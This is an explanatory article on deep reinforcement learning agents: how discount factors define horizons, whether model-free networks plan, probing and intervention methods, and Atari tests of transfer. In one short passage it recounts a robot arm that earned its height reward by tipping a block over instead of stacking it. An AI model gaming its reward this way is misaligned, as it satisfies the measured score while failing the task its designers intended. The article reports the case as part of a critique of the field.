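# Planning Horizons of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents, and Whether Their Plans Can Be Explained

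## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns, and what its horizon and its plan are

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical score. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers to make those decisions. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games and the team video game Dota 2, to control machinery and, more recently, to improve large language models. Critics hold that the resulting agents look only a little way ahead, fail when their task changes and are hard to explain. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what "looking ahead" means, because researchers use "horizon" for several quantities and "plan" for several things.

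### Agents, rewards and values

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game, and takes an action, such as pressing a button. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the designers assign to good and bad outcomes. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network.

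The simplest setting that *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes is a Markov decision process, in which the observation shows everything relevant about the state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the chosen action. An agent inside a maze sees only what is in front of it, so its policy also needs a memory. Designers often supply one by using a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next.

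Most actions in a long game earn nothing at once, and a policy that chased only the next reward would learn little from them. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward to come from a given situation, with later rewards counting for less. A common way to train it is temporal-difference learning. After each step from a situation s to the next situation s′, with reward r, the training program makes the correction

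V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V is the value estimate, η is a small learning rate and γ is the discount factor, usually a number a little below 1. Suppose that the estimate for the current situation is 5, the agent then collects a reward of 1, and it lands in a situation with an estimate of 6. With γ = 0.99 the new evidence points to 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the program nudges the old estimate up from 5 towards 6.94. Over millions of steps these corrections carry the effect of a reward backwards, from the situation where it arrived to the situations that led there. The value estimate then helps to train the policy: if an action turns out better than the estimate predicted, the program makes that action more likely.

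None of this requires the agent to know how its environment works. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls methods "model-free" if they learn from directly sampled experience, and "model-based" if they use a model to predict what the environment will do next. Researchers often call such a model a world model. MuZero, a game-playing agent, runs possible moves through its learned world model before each real move, which is decision-time planning. Dreamer, a series of agents known for playing Minecraft, uses its world model during training to generate imaginary experience for the policy to learn from. Murphy calls this background planning. After training, Dreamer's policy picks each action without running the model forward.

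### What the discount factor does

Training tries to raise the discounted return. Counted from step t, it is

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … = Σ γ^k r_(t+k), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it also favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read γ as a survival rate, so setting it to 0.99 amounts to assuming that the game has a 1% chance of stopping at every step.

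The discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, is the usual summary of how far ahead rewards count. Many papers, including *POMRL* (2022), call it the "effective planning horizon", which can be confusing because the formula doesn't involve a plan.

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the discount horizon is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. The weight on a reward falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps, its half-life, and to 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 after 100 steps. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and under the standard setting that *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) describes, the agent makes a decision every four frames, or 15 times a second. A hundred steps last 6.7 seconds, and the half-life is 4.6 seconds. OpenAI (2018) gives a similar figure, 4.4 seconds, for the longest half-life in the paper on Rainbow, an Atari agent.

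The weight on future rewards fades gradually and never reaches zero, so rewards beyond those seven seconds still count. If the agent earned a reward of 1 at every step forever, the first hundred steps would supply 63% of the return and later steps the other 37%. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a stricter measure, the ε-effective horizon, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, it equals log ε / log γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps, or about half a minute of Atari. The same agent therefore has a horizon of 69, 100 or 459 steps, depending on the convention. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) says only that the agent neglects rewards "far beyond" its effective horizon. Even a reward with a tiny weight can determine the agent's decision when no nearer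 reward competes with it.

Changing γ can change which action is best, and a larger γ does not always make the agent more willing to wait. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.1 the right branch is worth 4.5, so left is better. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so right is better. At γ = 0.9 the final loss weighs nearly as much as the gain before it, so the right branch is again worth 4.5 and left is better. The best choice switches at γ values of about 0.28 and 0.72. Between them, the loss is discounted enough relative to the gain that the right branch is worth more than 10.

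The discount factor also sets the horizon in decision steps, so the horizon's length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. With γ = 0.99, the discount horizon is 6.7 seconds at 15 decisions a second and 100 seconds at one decision a second. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated engine and varied the time Δt between decisions. To account for this, they set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where T is the physical time they wanted the horizon to cover. For controllers that adjusted fuel pressure separately in each segment of the engine, training worked better with this formula than with a fixed γ.

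### Four quantities behind the word "horizon"

Designers choose the discount horizon before training, and their reasons may be unrelated to the length of the task. *POMRL*, for instance, is about agents that estimate a world model from limited data. For these agents, the best γ for planning can be lower than the γ that designers use to judge the result, and it rises as the data improve.

Agents with a memory have a second setting, the number of steps over which gradients propagate in training. Training a recurrent network involves working out how each weight influenced the outcome and tracing that influence back through earlier steps. This takes a lot of computation, so engineers stop after a fixed number of steps. This gradient window can be much shorter than the discount horizon, as it was for OpenAI Five, a team of networks that played Dota 2. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness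 in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the agent was trained with γ = 1 − 1/6300 and with gradients traced through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, yet learned to play games that lasted an hour. At about 7.5 decisions a second, that γ gives a discount horizon of 6,300 steps, or some 14 minutes. The agent could still learn to act for rewards more than two seconds away, because a value estimate at the end of the window can stand in for all the rewards beyond it. The window does limit direct training of the memory. If a fact becomes useful a minute after the agent observes it, no gradient connects the two moments.

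Look-ahead depth is the number of future steps that an agent's computation takes into account when it chooses an action. The training code of a model-free agent doesn't set this number, so researchers have to find it by studying the trained network. OpenAI observed that OpenAI Five gave up quick gains, such as gold, for control of the map, and took this as support for its belief that the system was optimising over a long horizon. The observation is good evidence that distant rewards shaped the policy, but it doesn't establish the look-ahead depth, because a policy can learn to make such sacrifices during training and then make them in a game without computing their consequences.

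The last meaning of "horizon" is task length. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier introduction to the field, defines the "horizon of the problem" as the number of decisions to make, which depends only on the task. According to OpenAI, a Dota 2 game takes about 20,000 moves, while chess usually ends before move 40 and Go before move 150. For language-model agents, researchers often measure task length by the working time a skilled person would need.

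| Quantity | What determines it | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Discount horizon | The designers' choice of γ | 6,300 steps, about 14 minutes |
| Gradient window | The designers' choice of where to cut the chain | 16 steps, 2.1 seconds |
| Look-ahead depth | What the trained network computes | Open to measurement; the designers built in no search |
| Task length | The game | About 20,000 steps, 45 minutes on average |

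### A long task without a plan

In a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor of 1,000 numbered rooms. Each room has two doors, one that leads onward and one that ends the game with no reward. The only reward, a 1, comes when the agent takes the correct door out of the last room. The agent has a table with 1,000 rows that lists the correct door for every room number. At each step it reads the room's number, looks up the correct door and walks through it.

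This policy is optimal. The task is 1,000 steps long, but the look-ahead depth is zero because the agent never considers future rooms when it makes a decision. The discount horizon hardly matters. With γ = 0.99, the reward's discounted value at the entrance is about 0.00004, but the correct door is still the better choice because the other door has a value of zero.

Temporal-difference learning could fill in such a table from the far end, with a value of 1 for the last room, 0.99 for the room before it, and so on back to the entrance. Any looking ahead happens during training, and the table keeps only the results. Every Markov decision process, not just the corridor, has an optimal policy that maps states to actions, a standard result that *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates. Competent play over many steps is therefore not enough to establish that an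 agent plans.

Most interesting games have far more states than any table could hold, so a network has to produce good actions in situations that did not occur in training. A table can also fail when the game changes. If someone swaps the two doors in room 500, the table agent walks out of the game, while an agent with an accurate model of the altered corridor could work out the new route before setting off.

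### Plan, causal representation and search

To separate planners from agents like the one in the corridor, one needs a definition that refers to the inside of the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a study of a network that solves a box-pushing puzzle, offer three. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A plan is causally represented if it meets two conditions, which they state in terms of the network's current activations z_t (the numbers its units produce at step t), a possible future state of the environment s_k, and a simple model m such as logistic regression:

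- Prediction: from z_t and s_k, the model m can tell with sufficient accuracy which action a_k the agent will take in that future state, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average.
- Causality: when researchers modify z_t, the agent's later actions change to match, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) continues to hold.

The corridor shows why prediction alone would be too weak a condition. A model that receives the number of a future room can learn the correct door from that number and predict the agent's actions perfectly while ignoring z_t. But no change to the agent's internal state in room 1 affects which door it would take in room 500, so the agent fails the causality condition.

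The same paper defines search as generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. An agent can have a causally represented plan without search. For example, it might draft a single route and fix faults as it finds them, without comparing that route to any other.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a standard between the two. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model, which would have excluded model-free agents. Bush and colleagues instead accept any means of predicting consequences. They exclude background planning because they study what an agent does at the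 moment of decision.

Forming a plan and being guided by it correspond fairly closely to causal representation. The agent must also evaluate its plans, which is harder to test. Bush and colleagues accept as evidence of evaluation that an agent avoids or improves bad plans, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value that the network attaches to each plan. This difference partly explains why the two groups describe very similar Sokoban networks differently.

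### Saliency maps, probes and interventions

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an input, brightest in the areas that most affect the network's output. Researchers make one by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or by blurring patches of the image and measuring how much the output changes. For example, the map can show that an Atari agent's choice of action depends on the ball. It describes one output at one moment, so it does not show an action that the agent will take ten steps later.

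A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a fact from the agent's activations, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a given square. To train one, researchers run the agent, record its activations at every step and label each record with the fact. They then test the probe on fresh games. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer from whatever the activations retain of the input. Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 parameters. They also trained probes on the raw observation, and took only the improvement over that baseline as a sign that the network had represented the fact.

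Even when a probe easily beats its baseline, the network may not use the information the probe detects. Activations can contain by-products that no later layer uses, or information that only correlates with what the network relies on. One probe trained by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the next box with an F1 score of 74.2 out of 100 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). When they edited the activations to change that probe's prediction, the agent's action changed to match in only 5.5% of cases.

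Such an edit is an intervention. If h is the vector of activations and p holds the probe's weights, the output of a linear probe is h·p. To raise it to a chosen level α, Taufeeque and colleagues replace h with

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

which is the smallest change that has the desired effect on the probe. If the probe now indicates that a box will go left, and the agent then pushes the box left where it would otherwise have pushed it up, the network was very probably acting on that information. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a high α can make the agent act at random and a low α may do nothing. They also suspect that some edits failed because they altered the activations for one square of the board and left contradictory information in place for the others.

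## The argument that these agents look only a little ahead, transfer poorly and cannot be explained

The best-known criticisms of deep reinforcement learning date from 2016 to 2018 and were usually aimed at DQN (deep Q-network), a model-free agent that DeepMind trained to play Atari games from screen pixels. For each action, DQN estimates a Q-value, the discounted return expected from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Agents have changed a great deal since then, but many still learn by bootstrapping, which means training value estimates on other value estimates. The technical argument that agents have short horizons is based largely on bootstrapping.

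### The critics' case

*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) lists four shortcomings of deep reinforcement learning. It needs very large amounts of data. Its agents are brittle, in that a network that does well on one task often does very badly on a slightly different one. The agents are "strictly reactive", meaning they do no planning, causal reasoning or reasoning by analogy. They are also opaque, because it is hard to explain their actions through a chain of reasons that a person could follow.

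Garnelo and colleagues argued that the agents of the time could only react because they had no model of their environment. They attributed the poor transfer to shallow generalisation. A person new to Breakout who knows Pong soon sees that both games have a paddle and a ball, whereas DQN gradually builds a statistical picture of one game's screens without capturing what the two games share. As a remedy, they proposed a network that translates the screen into symbols, with a second component that learns rules about those symbols.

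Lake, Ullman and colleagues made a similar argument in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), where they contrasted recognising patterns with building causal models that support explanation. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus counted limited transfer and poor transparency among the ten main problems of deep learning in general.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), a practitioner who believed the technique could work eventually, complained mainly about how much experience it needs. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match the human score on the median Atari game, while most people pick such a game up in minutes. He also pointed out that tree search, which plans by trying out sequences of moves in the Atari emulator before each real one, easily outscores DQN, a model-free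 agent. Irpan admitted that the comparison is unfair because the search has a perfect model of the game and DQN has none, but he took it as a sign of how much harder an agent's job is without planning.

Another of his examples concerns the reasons for an agent's behavior. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The policy learned to earn the reward by tipping the block over instead of stacking it. The researchers could not have told from the reward alone which of the two it was doing.

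### How the claims support one another

Put together, the criticisms form a chain:

1. The agent has no model of its environment.
2. Without a model it cannot predict what its actions will lead to, so it cannot plan.
3. Without a plan it can only repeat reactions that earned rewards in training.
4. Memorised reactions fail when the task changes.
5. Memorised reactions have no reasons behind them, so the agent has nothing to report.

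People who make this argument often also claim that even a well-trained agent will act only for rewards in the next few seconds, because training gives distant rewards little weight and agents learn poorly from them.

The argument's first step is ambiguous. It can mean that the designers did not supply a model, or that the trained network contains nothing that functions as one. Garnelo and Irpan were describing algorithms, and they described them correctly. But a network may still learn a model when its algorithm does not call for one, and neither work examined the inside of a trained network to find out. The criticism also did not fit every agent of the time. Garnelo and colleagues cited Go as one of the field's successes, and AlphaGo, the program responsible, searched through possible continuations before each move.

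The lack of a plan also does not imply that an agent has only memorised reactions. In the corridor of 1,000 rooms from the previous section, a green lamp could hang over the correct door in every room. An agent that had learned to take the door under the lamp would have a look-ahead depth of zero, but it would get through a new corridor marked the same way without a mistake. If someone moved the lamps to the wrong doors, the same agent would fail in the first room. Its success after a change depends on whether the cue its policy relies on still indicates the right action. A planning agent can also fail if the change makes its model wrong.

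The lamp agent never plans, but anybody could state the reason for its actions in a sentence. An agent that does plan might hold its plan in activations that nobody can read. Whether an agent plans, whether its skill transfers and whether people can explain it are therefore separate questions.

### Why distant rewards are hard to learn from

In temporal-difference learning, each value estimate includes any error in the next one, plus some of its own. If there is no discounting and each step adds an error e in the same direction, the estimate is off by e one step from the end, by 2e two steps from the end, and by 1,000e at the start of a 1,000-step task. In practice, errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but Q-learning learns from the highest of several noisy estimates, which is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. This biases the errors upward.

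Designers can shorten the chain with n-step returns. The program adds up the rewards the agent actually received over n steps and uses an estimate for the rest. With n = 64, a 1,000-step task has about 16 links instead of 1,000.

Discounting also limits the build-up, because the effect of an error k steps away on the current value estimate is multiplied by γ^k. In the example above, the total cannot exceed e/(1 − γ), which is 100e at γ = 0.99 and 10e at γ = 0.9. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, calculate that a change in a value estimate 32 steps away has 21.1 times as much effect at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

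One could avoid bootstrapping altogether and wait for the actual return, but actual returns are noisy. If the reward at each step varies independently with variance σ², the discounted return has variance

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²)

which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and 500σ² at γ = 0.999. If a lucky step tends to lead to further lucky steps, the variance grows faster still. The agent has to detect the effect of a single action against this noise.

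That effect also shrinks with distance. Zhou, Dong and Kao note in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) that when the only reward is at the goal, the advantage of any one action shrinks exponentially with distance from the goal. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit, wasting a step when the exit is k steps away lowers the return from γ^k to γ^(k+1). At γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.009 at ten steps from the exit, 0.004 at a hundred and 0.00007 at five hundred. At five hundred steps, a network whose estimates are off by 0.001 cannot distinguish a good move from a wasted one. The table agent in the corridor avoided this problem only because its values were exact.

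A lower γ can therefore help an agent to learn, as the previous section mentioned for agents that plan with a model estimated from limited data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues made the case in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). A simplified version goes as follows. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the designers want a discount horizon of H*, and the agent plans with a shorter one, H. Using the shorter horizon misjudges any value by at most H* − H. Errors in the model add up to cH², where c shrinks as the data grow. The square arises because each wrong prediction can misjudge what follows by up to H, and the agent makes about H predictions that count. The worst-case error is

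(H* − H) + cH²

and it is smallest at H = 1/(2c), as long as that is below H*. If H* is 100 steps and c is 0.025, the best planning horizon is 20 steps (γ = 0.95). With more data, so that c falls to 0.01, it is 50 steps, and at c = 0.005 it reaches the full 100. Amit, Meir and Ciosek drew the general lesson in the title of a 2020 paper, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. A regulariser is a device that keeps a learner from fitting the noise in its data.

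### Experiments on long tasks

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of these ideas, using offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. If long tasks are hard only because data are scarce, an agent with enough data should solve them. The researchers chose four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes into a given arrangement, solving button puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task, they generated up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount.

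None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. On several tasks, their success rates levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Making the network 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. The same methods did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the length of the tasks may explain the failures, though using fewer cubes also makes a task simpler in other ways.

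To isolate the effect of the horizon, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock", a line of H states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared DQN using ordinary one-step targets with DQN using 64-step returns, for values of H from 256 to 4,096 and without discounting (γ = 1). The one-step version's performance fell faster as H grew. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's Q-values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. This is good evidence that errors accumulate through bootstrapping, and discounting cannot have caused the failure because there was none.

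The lock also has the same structure as the corridor, so an agent can solve it without look-ahead. The one-step agent failed on long locks because it did not learn to solve them, not because of how it planned when choosing actions.

On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues tried two ways of shortening the problem. Using n-step returns improved one of the standard methods on many tasks, with the same network and otherwise the same training. Splitting the policy in two, so that one part chooses a subgoal and the other tries to reach it, helped on a different set of tasks, including the eight cubes. Their own method, SHARSA, does both and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered them all. The researchers also simplified the tasks by giving the agents exact positions instead of images and by removing test goals unlike those in the data, so the tasks would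 probably be harder for a real robot.

Shortening the horizon can make a learner miss delayed penalties. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a toy task in which a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty at the very end. A learner that counts only the rewards within a short segment will always be greedy. The example applies to methods that ignore everything beyond the segment, whereas an n-step return ends with a value estimate, which can reflect the later penalty.

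Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, tested the effect of the discount horizon directly. Their task uses a puzzle called OneMax, in which a program must find a hidden string of n bits and is told after each guess how many bits are right. A genetic algorithm produces the guesses, and the agent decides at each step how many variants to try. A good run takes about 67 steps at n = 50 and 150 at n = 100. The discount horizon at γ = 0.99 is 100 steps, so the researchers expected the agent to do well on the small puzzle and fail on larger ones. The table gives the average number of guesses divided by n for the best policy found with a variant of DQN. Lower is better.

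| Policy | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule derived from theory | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |
| γ = 0.99, plain reward | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| γ = 1, plain reward | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| γ = 0.99, shifted reward | 4.92 | 5.44 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| γ = 1, shifted reward | 5.04 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 6.28 |

The plain-reward results fit the prediction. At γ = 0.99, the agent fell further behind the theoretical rule as the runs got longer, and without discounting it beat the rule at every size. But the shifted-reward results count against it. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward, which encourages exploration by making untried actions look better than familiar ones. The agent with a 100-step discount horizon then beat the rule at all four sizes, and removing the discount made it slightly worse. Evidently, a run longer than the discount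 horizon was not an obstacle in itself. The original agent had got stuck on the smallest number of variants, and either a longer horizon or more exploration could fix this. For PPO, another widely used algorithm, removing the discount did not solve the problem, which the researchers attributed to variance.

A finding from 2026 comes closer to what Garnelo and colleagues meant by "reactive". Zhou and colleagues studied policies that receive a goal along with the current state. To train such a policy, researchers commonly take a recording, pick a later state and treat it as the goal the agent had been pursuing. The further away that state is, the less it reveals about the action the agent took. For example, a robot can put three objects in place in six orders, so the final arrangement doesn't show which object it picked up first.

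In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a perfect planner broke each task into nearby subgoals and gave these to the policy one at a time, so the policy never had to aim far ahead during the test. Policies that had trained on distant goals still did worse, because they had become poor at reaching near ones. The damage was severe for behavioural cloning, which imitates recorded actions, and milder for reinforcement learning. The researchers also measured how much small changes in the inputs altered the action, and found that training on distant goals made policies less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state. Such a policy fits the critics' description quite well. Training can also partly undo the effect. When the researchers had long-horizon policies copy the sensitivities of a policy trained on near goals, performance improved across a suite of 16 environments.

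Che and colleagues separated the horizon an agent learns from and the horizon it acts on. Their Atari agent contains four networks with discount horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each passes its internal features to the next, but only the 100-step network chooses actions, and its errors do not alter the other three. The agent beat a standard agent on 40 of 57 games, with a median gain of about 5% of the gap between random and human play. A single network with as many parameters did worse, as did a version with all four horizons set to 100, so extra size does not explain the gain. Short horizons gave steadier training targets, and an agent could benefit from them while still valuing rewards over the longer horizon.

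### From a short discount horizon to a short plan

These results support a limited version of the horizon claim, which is that learning from distant rewards is hard. Bootstrapping, noise and uninformative goals all contribute to the difficulty. The results do not show that an agent with a short discount horizon makes short plans.

Discounting does make an agent short-sighted in one sense. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that is 500 steps away is worth 0.066 now, so an agent that must choose between it and an immediate reward of 0.1 will take the 0.1. Designers who want the agent to wait have to raise γ or change the rewards.

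The discount factor γ does not determine how far ahead an agent must compute. Suppose that a maze agent has γ = 0.9, which gives a discount horizon of 10 steps, and can reach the only reward by a route of 40 steps or one of 42. The routes are worth 0.0148 and 0.0120, so the shorter is better. To find this out by planning, the agent has to follow both routes to the end, at least four discount horizons away, but if it learned the answer in training, it can choose the shorter route with the same γ and a look-ahead depth of zero.

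A long discount horizon also does not imply deep look-ahead. Without discounting, the discount horizon in the corridor is infinite, but the table agent's look-ahead depth is still zero.

A discount horizon much shorter than the task also doesn't by itself mean that something is wrong. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the two-branch example in the previous section, gave agents up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, and discount horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best. The best horizon was longer when the rewards were more spread out or rarer. These agents stored their values in tables, so the exact figures may not carry over to deep networks. But the reason short horizons worked is general. If the next reward is usually close, an agent can do well over a long task by repeatedly heading for something nearby.

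An agent can also build a long plan out of short pieces. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, trained a simulated robot to build towers of up to eight cubes without demonstrations or external reward. The system learns which states tend to follow one another within about one discount horizon. A planner then places waypoints between the present state and the goal, each about one discount horizon from the last, and chooses how many to use. A plan with K waypoints therefore reaches about K + 1 discount horizons ahead. Established exploration methods never completed the eight-cube tower in a billion steps. The result refutes the idea that plans have to stop at the discount horizon, but it does not show that an ordinary model-free network plans, because the designers built the planner in.

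### What would refute each premise

The critics' premises make different predictions, and each needs its own test.

| Premise | Evidence that would refute it | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| An agent trained without a model cannot plan | A causally represented plan in a model-free network, which the agent improves when its consequences would be bad | High scores, or a probe that predicts future actions without an intervention |
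| The agent acts only for nearby rewards | The agent gives up a near reward for a larger one many discount horizons away | Success in a long game where useful rewards arrive every few seconds |
| The agent's look-ahead is short | Changing what the network represents about a distant step changes the present action to match | A large γ, or a long task |
| Without a plan, skills do not transfer | An agent that shows no sign of planning keeps its skill after its training cues change | Success on new levels that contain the same cues |
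| Nobody can explain the agent's choices | An account of the network's workings that correctly predicts what it will do in new situations and after interventions | A plausible story about a heat map |

Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones, because a network may hold a plan in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. One clear positive result would refute the claim that model-free training cannot produce a planner, but it would not show how many agents plan, and much of the critics' argument was about what deep reinforcement learning usually produces.

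## Atari agents: altered games and heat maps

Atari games are convenient for testing the claim that skills do not transfer, because researchers can change one detail of a game and compare a trained agent's scores without retraining it. They have run many such tests since 2017, and most agents have done badly. A low score alone is not enough to identify why an agent failed, and the tests have improved mainly at narrowing down the cause.

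### Early tests on Breakout and Amidar

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C, a leading model-free algorithm of the time, on a version of Breakout and then tested it on changed layouts without letting it practise on them. A3C averaged 0.6 points a game with the paddle a few pixels higher, and 9.6 with a wall in the middle of the screen. The researchers' own system, the Schema Network, scored 41 and 35. It learns rules about what happens when objects meet, such as a ball and a brick, and plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The rules still hold when the layout changes, so the system can make a new plan without further learning.

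The comparison has gaps that weaken its apparent support for the critics' view that planners transfer and reactive agents don't. The Schema Network received a list of the objects on the screen, while A3C received that information in only one version of the test, as extra image channels. These raised its score to 11 with the moved paddle but didn't help with the wall. More importantly, Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the original layout, so we can't tell how much of its skill it lost. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what is now usual. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports the missing baseline for a similar experiment, in which A3C scored over 400 points on ordinary Breakout and at most 3 on variants with the same dynamics. Starting from the trained network did not help an agent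 learn a variant and sometimes hindered it.

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid and earns points the first time it covers each line segment, while five enemies patrol the board. Every game starts in the same position, and the enemies follow a fixed schedule. An agent could therefore do well by learning one good route, much as the agent in the corridor did with its table.

To find out whether agents had learned more than that, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a copy of Amidar with an editable board. They started agents in states that ordinary play could never reach but that any competent player could handle. In one example, filling in a single line segment before play began put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell about tenfold. The agent, an improved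 version of DQN, did worst when segments were already filled or when it started somewhere new. It mostly stood still and often lost the game without covering any segments.

The altered boards were not much harder in themselves. Agents that trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of what the original agent earned on its own board, and those that trained with random starting positions earned 90%. (With enemies removed, even an agent that had trained that way earned only 14%, so low scores in that condition mean little.)

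Witty and colleagues also compared the agent's value estimates with the rewards it went on to collect. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and about as often too high as too low. In unfamiliar states, the estimates were always too high, so anyone using them to detect situations the agent couldn't handle would have been falsely reassured.

### Simplified games

A lower score on an altered game doesn't prove much if the change made the game harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues therefore chose mostly changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They made these changes with HackAtari, a tool that edits the game's memory while it runs. The tool offered 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 (*HackAtari*) and more than 224 variations of 33 games by 2025.

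The researchers tested six algorithms on 17 games and 32 variations of them. The algorithms were DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once. All the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. A quarter of the time, the emulator ignored the agent's choice and repeated the previous action, so an agent could not have succeeded by memorising a sequence of button presses.

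For comparison, 128 people played 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. The table gives average scores on the original game and then on the variation.

| Game and change | People | PPO | M-DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 20 → −16 | 9 → 6 |
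| Freeway: all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 34 → 0.4 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 13,588 → 81 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 8,349 → 28 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 95 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 284 → 15 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 6,183 → 820 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
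| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,961 → 1,412 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 variations and got worse on two, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. IMPALA's performance fell the least of the six algorithms, but it fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 variations. On average, IMPALA still beat expert human players on the altered games. After a change of colours in River Raid, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 that random button presses earn.

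To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of a random player and calculated the relative change:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

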